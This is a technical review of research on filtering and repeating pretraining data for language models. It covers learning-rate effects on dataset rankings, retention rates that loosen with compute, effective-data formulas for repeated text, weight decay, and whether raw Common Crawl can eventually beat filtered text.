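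The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM-Baseline and on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. DCLM-Baseline won at one common learning rate and lost at a slightly higher one. To see why this can happen, consider the effect of a single step with learning rate η:

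change in validation loss ≈ −a·η + b·η²

Here a measures how well the training text pushes the model in a direction that also helps on the validation text, and b measures the error from taking a long step along a curved path. If one dataset has a = 3 and b = 20, and another has a = 2 and b = 5, then at η = 0.01 the first lowers the loss by 0.028 and the second by 0.0195. At η = 0.1 the first lowers it by 0.10 and the second by 0.15, so the ranking reverses.

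Wang and colleagues ranked 23 datasets using small models and compared that ranking with one from larger models tuned separately for each dataset. They trained more than 20,000 models in all. At the usual learning rates, the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.75. When they cut the learning rate by a factor of 10 to 100 or more, the correlation rose above 0.92.

This casts some doubt on crossovers in other studies. Ardalani and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for every dataset and model size, the rate at which Wang and colleagues' 125-million-parameter models gave unreliable rankings. Some of the crossovers in QualityPajama may have occurred because that rate suits some datasets better than others.

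A model trained at a very low learning rate learns little, and the resulting ranking of datasets mostly reflects how closely each one resembles the validation text, which came from the Pile in these experiments. A developer who cares about other text or about benchmarks could still choose badly, although the low rate also improved predictions of most benchmark results. Wang and colleagues' largest models had 1 billion parameters, and none of their runs repeated any text.

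## Should filters be looser for larger training runs?

Most of the comparisons so far kept the same share of the pool, usually 10%, for both small and large models. A developer who tunes this retention rate on small models and then uses it for a large one assumes that the best rate does not change with scale. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence against this assumption. It studied models that learn to match images with captions, and found that a filter that helped in short training runs did worse than no filter in long ones. Two later studies of language models also found that the best filter is looser for larger runs, but a third found no clear trend.

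### The argument from repeated data

Goyal and colleagues started with 128 million image-caption pairs from Common Crawl. A popular filter, used to build the public LAION dataset, keeps a pair if OpenAI's CLIP model rates the image and caption as similar enough. About 10% of pairs pass, or 12.8 million in this pool. They trained CLIP-type models on the filtered pairs and on the whole pool, for 32 million to 640 million examples, and averaged each model's accuracy over 18 image tasks.

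After 128 million examples, filtering raised average accuracy by 7.5%. This advantage shrank as training continued, and beyond about 450 million examples, training on the whole pool gave better results. By then, a model trained on the filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times, while one trained on the whole pool had seen each pair only three or four times.

Goyal and colleagues' explanation is that a good example loses value each time the model sees it again. They write the error after n examples as

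error = a·n^b + d

where d is the error that no amount of data removes, and b is a negative number that measures how useful the data is. With b = −0.18, doubling the number of examples cuts the removable part of the error by about 12%. With b = −0.10, it cuts it by about 7%. Repetition weakens b by a constant factor on each pass:

b on pass k + 1 = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the number of repetitions that halve it.

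To measure these values, Goyal and colleagues ranked the pool with T-MARS, a filter that hides any text inside an image before comparing the image with its caption. They trained separate models on each of the top four tenths of the pool for up to ten passes. The value of b was −0.18 for the best tenth and −0.10 for the fourth. If τ is 4, b for the best tenth is −0.15 on the second pass, −0.11 on the fourth and −0.09 on the fifth, so by the fifth pass a new example from the fourth tenth is worth more than a repeated example from the best tenth. They found that the best tenth fell behind at about this point, after the fourth pass.

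They also worked out how to predict the result of training on several tenths combined without doing that training. A mixture's b is the average of its parts' b values, and its τ grows in proportion to its size. τ grows this way because the models compare each image with the captions of other pairs, so twice as many pairs offer four times as many comparisons. For accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, the predicted best selection was the top 10% for runs of up to 100 million examples, the top 20% for runs of 100 to 350 million, and the top 30% for longer runs. Actual training runs matched these predictions at both ends of the range, with the top 10% best at 32 million examples and the top 30% best at 640 million.

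This argument depends on the length of the run relative to the size of the pool. If both grew tenfold, the model would see each example as often as before, and there would be no reason to loosen the filter. Goyal and colleagues used one pool of 128 million pairs for these filtering experiments and do not know whether b and τ would be the same in a pool 100 times larger. They also say that language models rarely make more than three or four passes through their data, while CLIP models make 30 to 40 even at the largest scale.

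Even so, *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports a similar switch in language models when the selected text is scarce. Text between the 95th and 99th percentiles of quality gave the best results until about 5 billion training tokens, when a wider band starting at the 90th percentile overtook it. With ten times as much text to select from, the stricter band stayed ahead for all 30 billion training tokens. Over that range, a longer run favoured the looser filter only when the model had to train on the same text repeatedly.

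*Introspective X Training* (2026) reports that language models trained only on the top quality tier got worse results beyond about 10²¹ FLOPs. Its filtering experiments repeated the text up to eight times, so repetition may be the cause here too. The paper recommends keeping the weaker text and labelling every document with its quality, so the model can learn to tell good text from bad.

### Looser filters without repetition

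*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports a similar shift in models that saw each page only once. Mizrahi and colleagues ranked the text of Nemotron-CC with BETR, which favours pages similar to benchmark questions. They kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of tokens and trained a grid of models on each selection, varying model size up to 6.6 billion parameters and training length up to 152 billion tokens. Even the top 3% holds about 189 billion tokens, more than the longest run used.

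They fitted scaling laws to the results and used them to find the best retention rate for compute-optimal models, judged by average accuracy on the ten Core tests. Keeping 3% was best below about 10²¹ FLOPs, 10% was best around 10²², and 30% was best beyond 10²³. They summarised the trend with a formula:

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

In the formula F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25, F is the percentage of tokens to keep and C is the training compute in FLOPs. F doubles with every 16-fold increase in compute, rising from 4% at 10²⁰ FLOPs to about 22% at 10²³. It reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, so by this formula a developer with that much compute should not filter the pool.

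Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that small models need selective text, while larger ones can learn from noisier but more varied text. A strict filter may also remove pages that help a model only after it has learned most of what the best pages offer. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments do not test either directly.

### How far the formula can be trusted

The largest model in these experiments used about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The switch from 3% to 10% is therefore mostly within the tested range, but the switch to 30% is a projection to about 17 times that compute. The formula reaches 100% at about 6,500 times the compute of the largest run, and this estimate is sensitive to rounding. If the exponent printed as 0.25 were 0.245, the formula would reach 100% at 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, and if it were 0.255, at 1.2 × 10²⁵. The formula is also a smooth line through the results for only four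 retention rates, and Mizrahi and colleagues note that another type of curve might fit better as the rate approaches 100%.

Keeping 100% of this pool is also very different from training on raw Common Crawl. Nemotron-CC had already removed other languages, duplicates and much of the worst text, and about 30% of its tokens come from text reworded by a model. Developers cannot use the formula to decide when to stop removing menus, keyword lists and other junk.

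Mizrahi and colleagues fitted two more formulas, in which F changes much more slowly. For models trained on DCLM-RefinedWeb, the less heavily processed pool, the formula is F = 6 × 10⁻³ × C^0.14. For a model fixed at 6.6 billion parameters and trained on increasing amounts of Nemotron-CC, it is F = 0.26 × D^0.13, where D is the number of training tokens. The table gives the percentage of tokens to keep under each formula.

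| Training compute (FLOPs) | Nemotron-CC, compute-optimal models | DCLM-RefinedWeb, compute-optimal models | Nemotron-CC, 6.6 billion parameters throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 10²¹ | 7% | 5% | 6% |
| 10²² | 13% | 7% | 8% |
| 10²³ | 22% | 10% | 11% |
| 10²⁴ | 40% | 14% | 14% |
| Compute at which F reaches 100% | 4 × 10²⁵ | about 10³⁰ | about 3 × 10³⁰ |

The formulas agree at 10²⁰ FLOPs but differ by almost a factor of three at 10²⁴. The difference between the two pools probably comes from the quality of their lower-ranked pages. Unfiltered Nemotron-CC gives better models than unfiltered DCLM-RefinedWeb, so a looser filter on Nemotron-CC lets in better text.

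The last column is the most relevant to developers who train far beyond the compute-optimal point. The compute-optimal models in this study were trained on 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, while developers now often use hundreds. If extra compute goes to training the same model for longer, the best filter loosens only slowly. Most of the change in the first column comes from making the model larger. For a 6.6-billion-parameter model, keeping 30% never beat keeping 10%, even when Mizrahi and colleagues projected its results to nearly 10²⁴ FLOPs.

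All three formulas assume an unlimited supply of text at the chosen level of quality. A real pool has a fixed size, so a long run on a small selection would have to repeat it many times. That is a separate reason to keep more text.

### A study that found no clear trend

Nait Saada and colleagues studied the same question in an appendix to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* and did not find the pattern. They ranked the pages of RedPajama-V2 with quality classifiers built from different sets of good examples, then trained models on different shares of the top-ranked pages. They varied model size and the number of training tokens, and no run repeated any text.

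Nait Saada and colleagues plot accuracy against training compute for each set of good examples and each accuracy measure, and mark the share of text that gave the best result at each level of compute. The best share changes with compute, but they saw no clear trend once they allowed for noise, and they describe the results as relatively inconclusive. They say the conclusions drawn from BETR rely on extrapolation, which probably explains the disagreement.

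That criticism applies to the 30% rate, which Mizrahi and colleagues did not find to be best in any run of comparable size. It applies less to the switch from 3% to 10%, because their largest runs were big enough to test most of it.

The two studies also cover different amounts of compute. The training set-ups that Nait Saada and colleagues list range from a 125-million-parameter model trained on 8 billion tokens (6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs) to a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 120 billion tokens (about 9.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs). Mizrahi and colleagues found that keeping 3% was best at all scales below 10²¹ FLOPs, so from their results one would not expect a clear switch in these smaller runs.

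Noise would also make a small shift in the best retention rate hard to see. Nait Saada and colleagues judged each selection on individual measures, including MMLU, where models this small score close to chance. Two retention rates on either side of the best one probably give nearly equal scores, so random variation could easily determine which scores higher. If the scores are that close, a developer who chose a slightly too strict or too loose rate would lose little.

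Their results therefore neither confirm nor rule out a shift at larger scale. But they suggest that any shift below 10²¹ FLOPs is too small, or depends too much on the classifier and the test, for a developer to rely on.

### Beam's wider selection

In May 2026, Mohri and colleagues still described the evidence for looser filters at larger budgets as anecdotal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* adds a test with larger training runs. Reflection AI used its quality classifier to divide English web text into 20 tiers with equal numbers of tokens. It then trained models on the top few tiers, sampling evenly from them, and compared their validation loss.

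The test models came from the company's series of increasingly large models, which have from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. The best choice was to keep the top three tiers, or 15% of the text, for the smallest models tested and the top six, or 30%, for the largest.

This result includes the effect of repetition, because Reflection AI fixed the number of training tokens that had to come from web text, and a selection with fewer tiers had to repeat its text more often. Beam's final run used 8.3 trillion tokens of English web text drawn from 5.5 trillion unique tokens in nine tiers, an average of 1.5 passes. Reaching 8.3 trillion tokens would take about 2.3 passes over six tiers or 4.5 over three. The test models on the ladder repeated text at about the same rates.

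Larger models may have done better with more tiers because they benefit more from varied text, or because repetition harms them more. This experiment does not show which explanation is right. In Chudnovsky and colleagues' 2026 experiments on repeated text, the number of copies that did the most harm was lower for larger models. This fits the second explanation, but their largest model had only 344 million parameters.

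Reflection AI's final run was much longer than any in this test, so the company erred on the side of keeping more text and used the top nine tiers, or 45%. Beam's pretraining used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, with 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens. The BETR formula for Nemotron-CC gives 54% at that level of compute, which is close to 45%, but there are several reasons to think the agreement may be a coincidence.

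Reflection AI kept 45% of 14.9 trillion tokens of English web text that had already been deduplicated and filtered by rules. The text it kept is only 14% of the 47 trillion tokens that remained after deduplication alone, and less than 7% of the 101 trillion tokens before it. The BETR formula gives a much lower figure, 16%, at Beam's level of compute, but for a different pool, DCLM-RefinedWeb.

The runs also differed in how many tokens they used per parameter. Beam trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, roughly 100 times the ratio that the compute-optimal formula assumes. Together, the two Nemotron-CC formulas imply that F grows roughly as N^0.37 × D^0.13, where N is the number of parameters and D is the training length. For a model of Beam's size and training length, F is between 23% and 32%, depending on which formula sets the starting point.

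The two studies also ranked pages and chose retention rates differently. BETR ranks pages by their similarity to benchmark questions, and Mizrahi and colleagues chose the retention rate by accuracy on those benchmarks. Reflection AI trained its classifier on a large model's judgments of quality and chose the tiers by loss on held-out text. Held-out loss probably favours looser filters, because models trained on a narrow selection tend to predict ordinary web pages less well. Reflection AI's 45% was also a cautious choice for a larger run, and the company did not test whether it was the best rate at full scale.

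Reflection AI's own results are a more direct guide to its choice. If the test covered the whole ladder, the best share, F, doubled while model size grew 20-fold and compute grew 400-fold. F would then grow roughly as C^0.12. That exponent is about half the one in the main BETR formula and close to the 0.13 and 0.14 in the other two. Extending the trend to Beam's size gives about 41%, or eight tiers. This estimate is rough because each tier is 5% of the text and only the two ends of the trend are known.

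## What happens when the filtered data runs out?

When a training run needs more tokens than a strict filter leaves, the developer can repeat the filtered text or loosen the filter and accept lower-quality text. For example, Reflection AI trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion, so a run of that length on DCLM-Baseline alone would go through the dataset more than six times. DCLM-RefinedWeb, a looser selection from the same crawls, has 24 trillion tokens, enough for a single pass.

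The shortage will probably get worse. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3%, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold.

Reflection AI did some of both for Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists 13.7 trillion unique tokens, and the model trained on them 1.73 times on average, with about 1.5 passes over the English web text and 2.3 over the code.

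### How much a repeated token is worth

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) introduced the formula that most later work builds on. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters, on subsets of C4. Some runs used only fresh text, and others repeated a smaller set to reach the same length. When the largest model was trained on 44 billion tokens four times, its validation loss was only 0.5% higher than after a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

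They summarise such results as "effective data", the number of fresh tokens that would be worth as much as the repeated ones:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repetitions, one less than the number of epochs. R* is a constant that sets how fast repeated text loses its value, and its fitted value is about 15. D′ replaces D in the scaling law. The table gives the result for a dataset of any size.

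| Epochs | Effective data, in multiples of the dataset | Average value of each token processed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 98% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 6.3 | 5.5 | 87% |
| 10 | 7.8 | 78% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 66% |
| Unlimited | 16 | – |

By this formula, 24 trillion tokens of repeated DCLM-Baseline are worth about 21 trillion fresh tokens of the same quality. If the scaling law's exponent for data were 0.3, that shortfall would raise the data term of the loss by only about 4%. The formula also implies that no number of epochs can make a dataset worth more than 16 times its size.

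Repeating data can make a model worse, but the formula cannot predict this. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained for 44 epochs, the loss rose partway through the run, and the formula badly underestimated the final loss. According to Kim and colleagues, Muennighoff's team left out most such runs when fitting the formula. It is therefore more reliable for a few epochs than for dozens.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tested whether filtering is worthwhile when it forces repetition. From 178 billion tokens, they kept the quarter with the lowest perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. They then trained models of 4.2 billion parameters on the remaining 44 billion tokens for almost two epochs, or 84 billion tokens in total. The filter improved the average score over 19 language tasks. Strict deduplication left only 21 billion tokens, repeated four times, and did not help. Filtering helped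 more on a noisier dataset, and they recommend reserving it for noisy data. Two epochs is a mild test, though, since under the formula the second pass is worth almost as much as the first.

### Ten passes over the best tenth

Fang and colleagues ran a harsher test with DCLM-Baseline, the top 10% of RefinedWeb. For the same number of training tokens, a model can train on the selected text ten times or on all of RefinedWeb once.

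Training for ten epochs with ordinary settings did a lot of damage. Fang and colleagues reduced it by raising the weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and makes it harder for a model to memorise particular passages. The table gives DCLM's 22-test average for models of 12.6 billion parameters, each trained for 252 billion tokens.

| Epochs of DCLM-Baseline text | Unique tokens | Default weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
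|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 billion | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 126 billion | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 50 billion | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 25 billion | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of the 6.1 points lost by training for ten epochs. The differences in the first three rows are mostly under a point and may be noise. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of epochs, which would be a factor of 3.2 for ten epochs. Doubling it worked better than tripling it here, so the rule is only approximate.

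With weight decay adjusted in this way, ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline beat one epoch of RefinedWeb at every compute budget tested, a range of more than one order of magnitude. The lead was larger on MMLU than on the 22-test average. Filtering did not make the text hold up better under repetition. When Fang and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, the gains from extra epochs in predicting held-out C4 text tailed off in much the same way for all three. Filtered text does well over ten epochs because it gives better results from the first epoch.

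How much repetition a model could tolerate depended mainly on the number of training tokens per parameter. Fang and colleagues fixed the model size and training length, then reduced the number of unique tokens. With enough repetition, DCLM-Baseline fell behind RefinedWeb, but this took more repetitions for models with more tokens per parameter. A larger model trained for the same length reached that point after fewer repetitions. A plausible reason is that a model that is small for its training length has less spare capacity for memorising. If this holds at larger scale, ten passes through DCLM-Baseline should harm a 38-billion-parameter model, at 1,000 tokens per parameter, less than a 1.9-trillion-parameter model, at 20 tokens per parameter.

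Fang and colleagues expect that when data is much scarcer than compute, repeating DCLM-Baseline many times will work worse than making a couple of passes over RefinedWeb. The effective-data formula shows how this could happen. Suppose each token of a strict selection is worth two tokens of a looser one that is ten times as large. Ten passes over the strict text then provide effective data equal to 15.5 times the strict text's size, compared with 10 times for one pass over the looser text. The two are equal after about 28 passes over the strict text, or 2.8 over the looser text, and beyond that the looser text is better. The formula ignores overfitting, so the looser text would probably become better sooner than this.

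Fang and colleagues did not compare either extreme with intermediate options, such as keeping the top 20% or 30% of the data and repeating it a few times.

The full dataset contains copies of some documents, so ten epochs on it would show a model those documents far more than ten times. The random samples used in these runs leave out most of the copies. Deduplication lowered scores by 1.7 points after one epoch but raised them by 0.5 points after ten. Fang and colleagues suspect that deduplication will matter more as runs and repeat counts grow.

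### When a wider selection wins

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, a May 2026 study from Apple, makes nearly the opposite recommendation, which is to loosen the filter when good text is scarce rather than repeat the best text too many times.

Each run in the study mixes a scarce "target" set with ordinary web text that never repeats. If a share h of the training tokens comes from the target set, the number of times the model sees that set is

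r = h × total training tokens / tokens in the target set

For the experiments on quality, the researchers ranked DCLM documents with the DCLM fastText classifier. The top 1% contained only 26 million tokens, and the widest band, from the 80th to the 99th percentile, contained 982 million. They trained 100-million-parameter models for up to 30 billion tokens, with h between 10% and 100%, and measured loss on the classifier's training text.

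Models trained on the top 1% overfitted quickly. A tenth of the way through training, only the runs with h at 10% had not yet done so, and they had trained on that text about 12 times by then. By the end of training, the best loss was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with the band from the 90th to the 99th percentile. As the previous section described, the best choice moved to this wider band after about 5 billion tokens. When every band held five times as much text, the change came at about 14 billion tokens, and with ten times as much it did not happen.

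The researchers then cut four selections, from the top 1% to the top 20%, to about the same size (132 to 139 million tokens), so the models saw each one equally often. Stricter selections then gave lower loss at every stage of training. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a very strict filter can raise a model's loss on the classifier's good examples even when no text repeats. The equal-size test suggests that the top 1% had done badly because of repetition rather than this effect.

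The results are easier to reconcile once the two designs are side by side:

| | Fang and colleagues | *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 12.6 billion parameters | 100 million parameters |
| Strictest selection | 25 billion tokens (top 10%) | 26 million tokens (top 1%) |
| Selected tokens per parameter | 2 | 0.26 |
| Times the model sees the selection | 10 | over 100 by the end of the longest runs |
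| Looser alternative | the whole pool | the next bands down |
| Weight decay | raised for repeated text | fixed |
| Measure | accuracy on 22 tests | loss on the classifier's training text |

The number of passes probably explains most of the disagreement. Under the effective-data formula, each extra pass up to the tenth is still worth more than half as much as fresh text. A hundred passes are far beyond the formula's ceiling of 16, so most of that training is wasted even before overfitting sets in. When the mixture study had ten times as much text, and so a tenth of the repetition, the stricter selection was better, as Fang and colleagues found.

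Weight decay may account for some of the rest. Fang and colleagues lost 3.4 points at ten epochs when they left it unchanged, and the mixture study left it unchanged throughout. Nobody has tested whether stronger weight decay would have changed the result for the top 1% there. The choice of alternative also matters, because Fang and colleagues compared the selected text with a much worse pool, while the mixture study compared it with text only slightly further down the ranking, which is harder to beat.

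The mixture study also shows that repetition does less harm when only part of the training text repeats. In its experiments with German, French and Swahili text mixed into English, the best number of repetitions rose with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20. The researchers think the steady supply of fresh text keeps the model from memorising the repeated text. A developer could therefore train on a wider selection and repeat only the best text within it. Reflection AI used this approach for Beam's English web text, repeating the top quality tiers up to about twice and using the lower ones less often. In its tests, this was about 10% more compute-efficient than sampling all nine tiers equally.

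### Different kinds of text tolerate different amounts

How many times text can safely be repeated also varies widely between kinds of text, which a rule such as "four epochs are safe" doesn't reflect. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), Li, Gu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and ByteDance mixed fresh web text with a set of code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medical text that the model saw one to seven times. The size of that set was 2.5% to 10% of the run's total training tokens. Every run had the same number of training tokens per parameter, more than 100.

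The number of repetitions that gave the lowest loss on held-out text of the same kind was:

| Repeated text | Best number of passes |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5–6 |
| Code | 4–5 |
| Wikipedia | 3–4 |
| Medical | 3–4 |

In these runs, each extra pass also raised the repeated text's share of the training mixture, displacing some web text. Li and colleagues ran a separate comparison with that share fixed, so more repetition meant fewer unique tokens. Replacing fresh mathematics with mathematics seen four times raised the loss only slightly. Two passes over Wikipedia text did little harm, but with more passes the loss on it rose sharply. Loss on news and scientific papers, which were not repeated, barely changed when repeated mathematics replaced fresh mathematics.

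The best number of passes was lower for kinds of text with a higher validation loss, with a correlation of −0.94. Li and colleagues explain this as a balance between learning what is general in the text and learning what is accidental. Each pass teaches the model more of both, and hard-to-predict text has more that is accidental. The correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it rests on four kinds of text, and the runs within each kind are naturally similar. If the pattern holds more widely, ordinary web prose, which is hard to predict, may tolerate less repetition than code or mathematics. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues did not repeat web text, but it fits Beam's mixture, in which code and science text had more passes than English web pages.

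The learning rate schedule also affects how many times data can be repeated before repetition does harm. This limit was highest for models trained at a constant rate, and the earlier in the run the rate began to fall, the lower the limit was. The mixture study used a constant rate, so its figure of 15 to 20 passes may be too high for runs that lower the rate towards the end, as is common.

### If compute were unlimited

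The experiments so far compare runs of equal length. Kim and colleagues asked how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens from DCLM. The largest was 140 times the compute-optimal size for that much text.

With standard settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually raised the validation loss. Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for each model size. The best weight decay for the larger models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1, and the best number of epochs was 8 for the larger models and 16 for the smaller ones. With these settings, loss fell steadily as the models grew.

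They also tried ensembles, which average the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text. The table gives the best loss for the standard settings and, for the other methods, the loss that fitted curves approach as the size or number of models increases.

| Method | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Standard settings, best size and number of epochs | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, ever larger models | 3.43 |
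| Tuned ensemble of ever more 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 |
| Ever more, ever larger models | 3.17 |

Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard settings would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. That estimate depends on several layers of fitted curves. However, they also trained an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, which matched what the standard settings achieve with 3.75 times as much text. The advantage held at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens.

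These savings in text take far more compute. The single 1.4-billion-parameter model had 140 times the compute-optimal number of parameters and was trained for eight epochs, which took about 1,100 times the compute of one compute-optimal pass. It performed as well as standard training would on 2.09 times as much text. Doing the same with all of DCLM-Baseline would require a model of about 27 trillion parameters. Distillation gives a smaller model to run but does not remove the compute needed for training. A single 300-million-parameter model trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's gain.

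The approach is more practical for specialised text, which is already scarce. Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, each trained for several epochs, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. They describe this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. Part of the saving comes from better training settings, because the model trained on 73 billion tokens used the original settings. Smaller training batches alone raised the average with 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

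The number of useful passes can vary for the same text, which matters to a developer choosing a filter. But Kim and colleagues used text from a single filtered source, so their results do not show whether tuned settings would favour a strict selection or a loose one.

### Making small tests repeat as often as the real run

Small test models rarely run out of text, which can hide the drawback of a strict filter. As the previous section noted, if Beam had kept only the top three quality tiers, its final run would have gone through the English web text about 4.5 times. A test model with 1 billion active parameters, trained on as many tokens per parameter as Beam, needs about 0.36 trillion tokens of English web text. The top three tiers hold about 1.8 trillion, so the test model would not repeat any text.

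Wang and colleagues called this an open problem in 2025, and their own method for comparing datasets with small models covers only single-epoch runs. Reflection AI's solution, described earlier, is to shrink the data available to each test model in proportion to the length of its training. The company calls this data-limited subsampling and credits it to Muennighoff and colleagues. A model with 1 billion active parameters trains on about 1/23 as many tokens as Beam, so it gets about 1/23 of the unique tokens from each source.

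The table applies this to Beam's final mixture.

| Source | Unique tokens, Beam | Unique tokens, test model | Training tokens, test model | Passes in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web | 5.5 trillion | 236 billion | 356 billion | 1.5 |
| Code | 3.6 trillion | 156 billion | 361 billion | 2.3 |
| Science and technical text | 2.7 trillion | 115 billion | 243 billion | 2.1 |
| Web text in other languages | 1.7 trillion | 71 billion | 51 billion | 0.7 |

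With a filter that keeps only the top three tiers, the test model would now see its English web text 4.5 times too. Subsampling also matters for testing changes that add text, because new text helps a model that has been repeating its data more than one that has not. A test without subsampling would miss most of that benefit.

The method assumes that a given number of passes over the data harms small and large models about equally. Li and colleagues offer some support for this. They found that with tokens per parameter held constant, the best number of passes rose slightly with model size, so a number that is safe in a small test should also be safe in the full run. Earlier studies, including the mixture study, found that larger models tolerate less repetition. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to those studies not lengthening training in proportion to model size. Their result is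 more relevant here because Reflection AI also keeps tokens per parameter constant across its test models.

Duplication is harder to reproduce in a small test, because a random sample leaves out most of the copies. Fang and colleagues therefore propose keeping or dropping each group of copies as a whole, as in their experiment described earlier. Reflection AI removed exact and fuzzy duplicates from its web text before sampling, which should limit the problem, although pages with the same content in different words would remain.

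## Can unfiltered Common Crawl beat filtered data?

Goyal and colleagues found that unfiltered data worked best in long training runs for models that match images with captions. Mohri and colleagues tested this for language models in May 2026, and in their small-scale experiments raw Common Crawl eventually beat every filtered version. They forecast that the same will happen with the whole of DCLM-Pool at about 10³⁰ FLOPs, roughly a thousand times the compute of the largest training run with a public estimate. The small-scale result is fairly solid for the filters they tried, but the forecast is much less certain.

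### The lowest loss at any compute

Most comparisons of filters give every dataset the same amount of compute. Mohri and colleagues asked instead how low the loss can go with a given body of text if compute is no obstacle. For a dataset D, they look for

L*(D) = the lowest loss over all model sizes M and training lengths N

In practice they trained models of several sizes, doubling the training length until the loss levelled off or they ran out of compute. The experiments took over 20,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips.

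The researchers could not train on all of Common Crawl, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM-Pool and applied the filters to those. A filter that keeps 13% of the archive also keeps about 13% of a sample, so the ratio of raw to filtered text stays about the same. The researchers trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters and tuned the weight decay for each one, since most runs repeated their text many times.

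They averaged the loss across the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu, and Cosmopedia (a collection of texts that a language model wrote). All three are cleaner than the unfiltered pool, which makes the result more convincing. Models trained on filtered text tend to predict ordinary web pages worse, so a test on raw web text would have favoured the unfiltered pool.

### Where the curves cross

On the smallest sample, Mohri and colleagues compared the raw text with five filtered versions: English pages only, the Gopher repetition rules, the stop-word rule, all the RefinedWeb rules, and the full DCLM-Baseline pipeline. The raw text gave the highest loss of the six with little compute, but the lowest with the most compute. For models of 330 million parameters or more, it gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions after enough training, and this happened sooner for larger models. The lowest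 loss, 3.37, came from a model of 1 billion parameters trained on the raw text, and larger models seemed likely to improve on it.

A small model with 15 million parameters, trained on raw text, showed no sign of ever overtaking models trained on text from the four looser filters, although its loss was still falling after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes over the data.

DCLM-Baseline, the strictest filter, was at a disadvantage in this test because it keeps only about 14 million tokens of the sample, so a run of 10 billion tokens would go through them about 700 times. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, about seven times what the filter keeps. The raw text and the looser filters still did better with large models and long training.

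The English, stop-word and RefinedWeb filters all discard most text in other languages, yet the raw text eventually beat the English-only text at predicting English. Text in other languages therefore seems to help a large model, or at least not to harm it. Of the five filters, only the repetition rules treat all languages alike, and at every level of compute at least two other datasets did better than the one filtered with those rules. Mohri and colleagues did not test a filter that removes junk equally well in every language, which the developer of a multilingual model would want.

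### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token sample to find out how bad text can get before it does harm.

The researchers built the random-string documents from a vocabulary of 10,000 invented words, each three to eight random letters long, so they contain nothing to learn about language. Shuffled documents contain a little more to learn. They are real Common Crawl pages from outside the sample with their words in random order, so a page about France still mentions Paris but has no intact sentences.

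Adding any amount of random strings or shuffled documents to the sample made the 15-million-parameter model worse. With random strings, larger models did almost as well as with the sample alone, and adding 20% random text improved the result slightly, perhaps because the noise made the model less likely to memorise. With shuffled documents, the 330-million-parameter model did better than with the sample alone after about 11 billion training tokens, except when the shuffled text was eight times the size of the sample. That run had not caught up by 100 billion tokens, but its loss was still falling.

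The gain probably comes from the extra pages, whose words still show which topics go together. Part of it could also come from less repetition. In a run of 11 billion tokens, a model goes through the original sample 16 times if it trains on nothing else, but only about five times if shuffled text makes up two thirds of the mixture.

Shuffled text did harm only at the start of a document. When Mohri and colleagues measured the loss on only the first token of each page, the mixture with twice as much shuffled text as ordinary text lost its advantage. After a few words, a model can detect that a page is shuffled and adjust its predictions. It has no such evidence before the first word, so training on shuffled pages distorts its prediction of that word, and a larger model would have the same problem. This probably has little effect on most uses of a language model.

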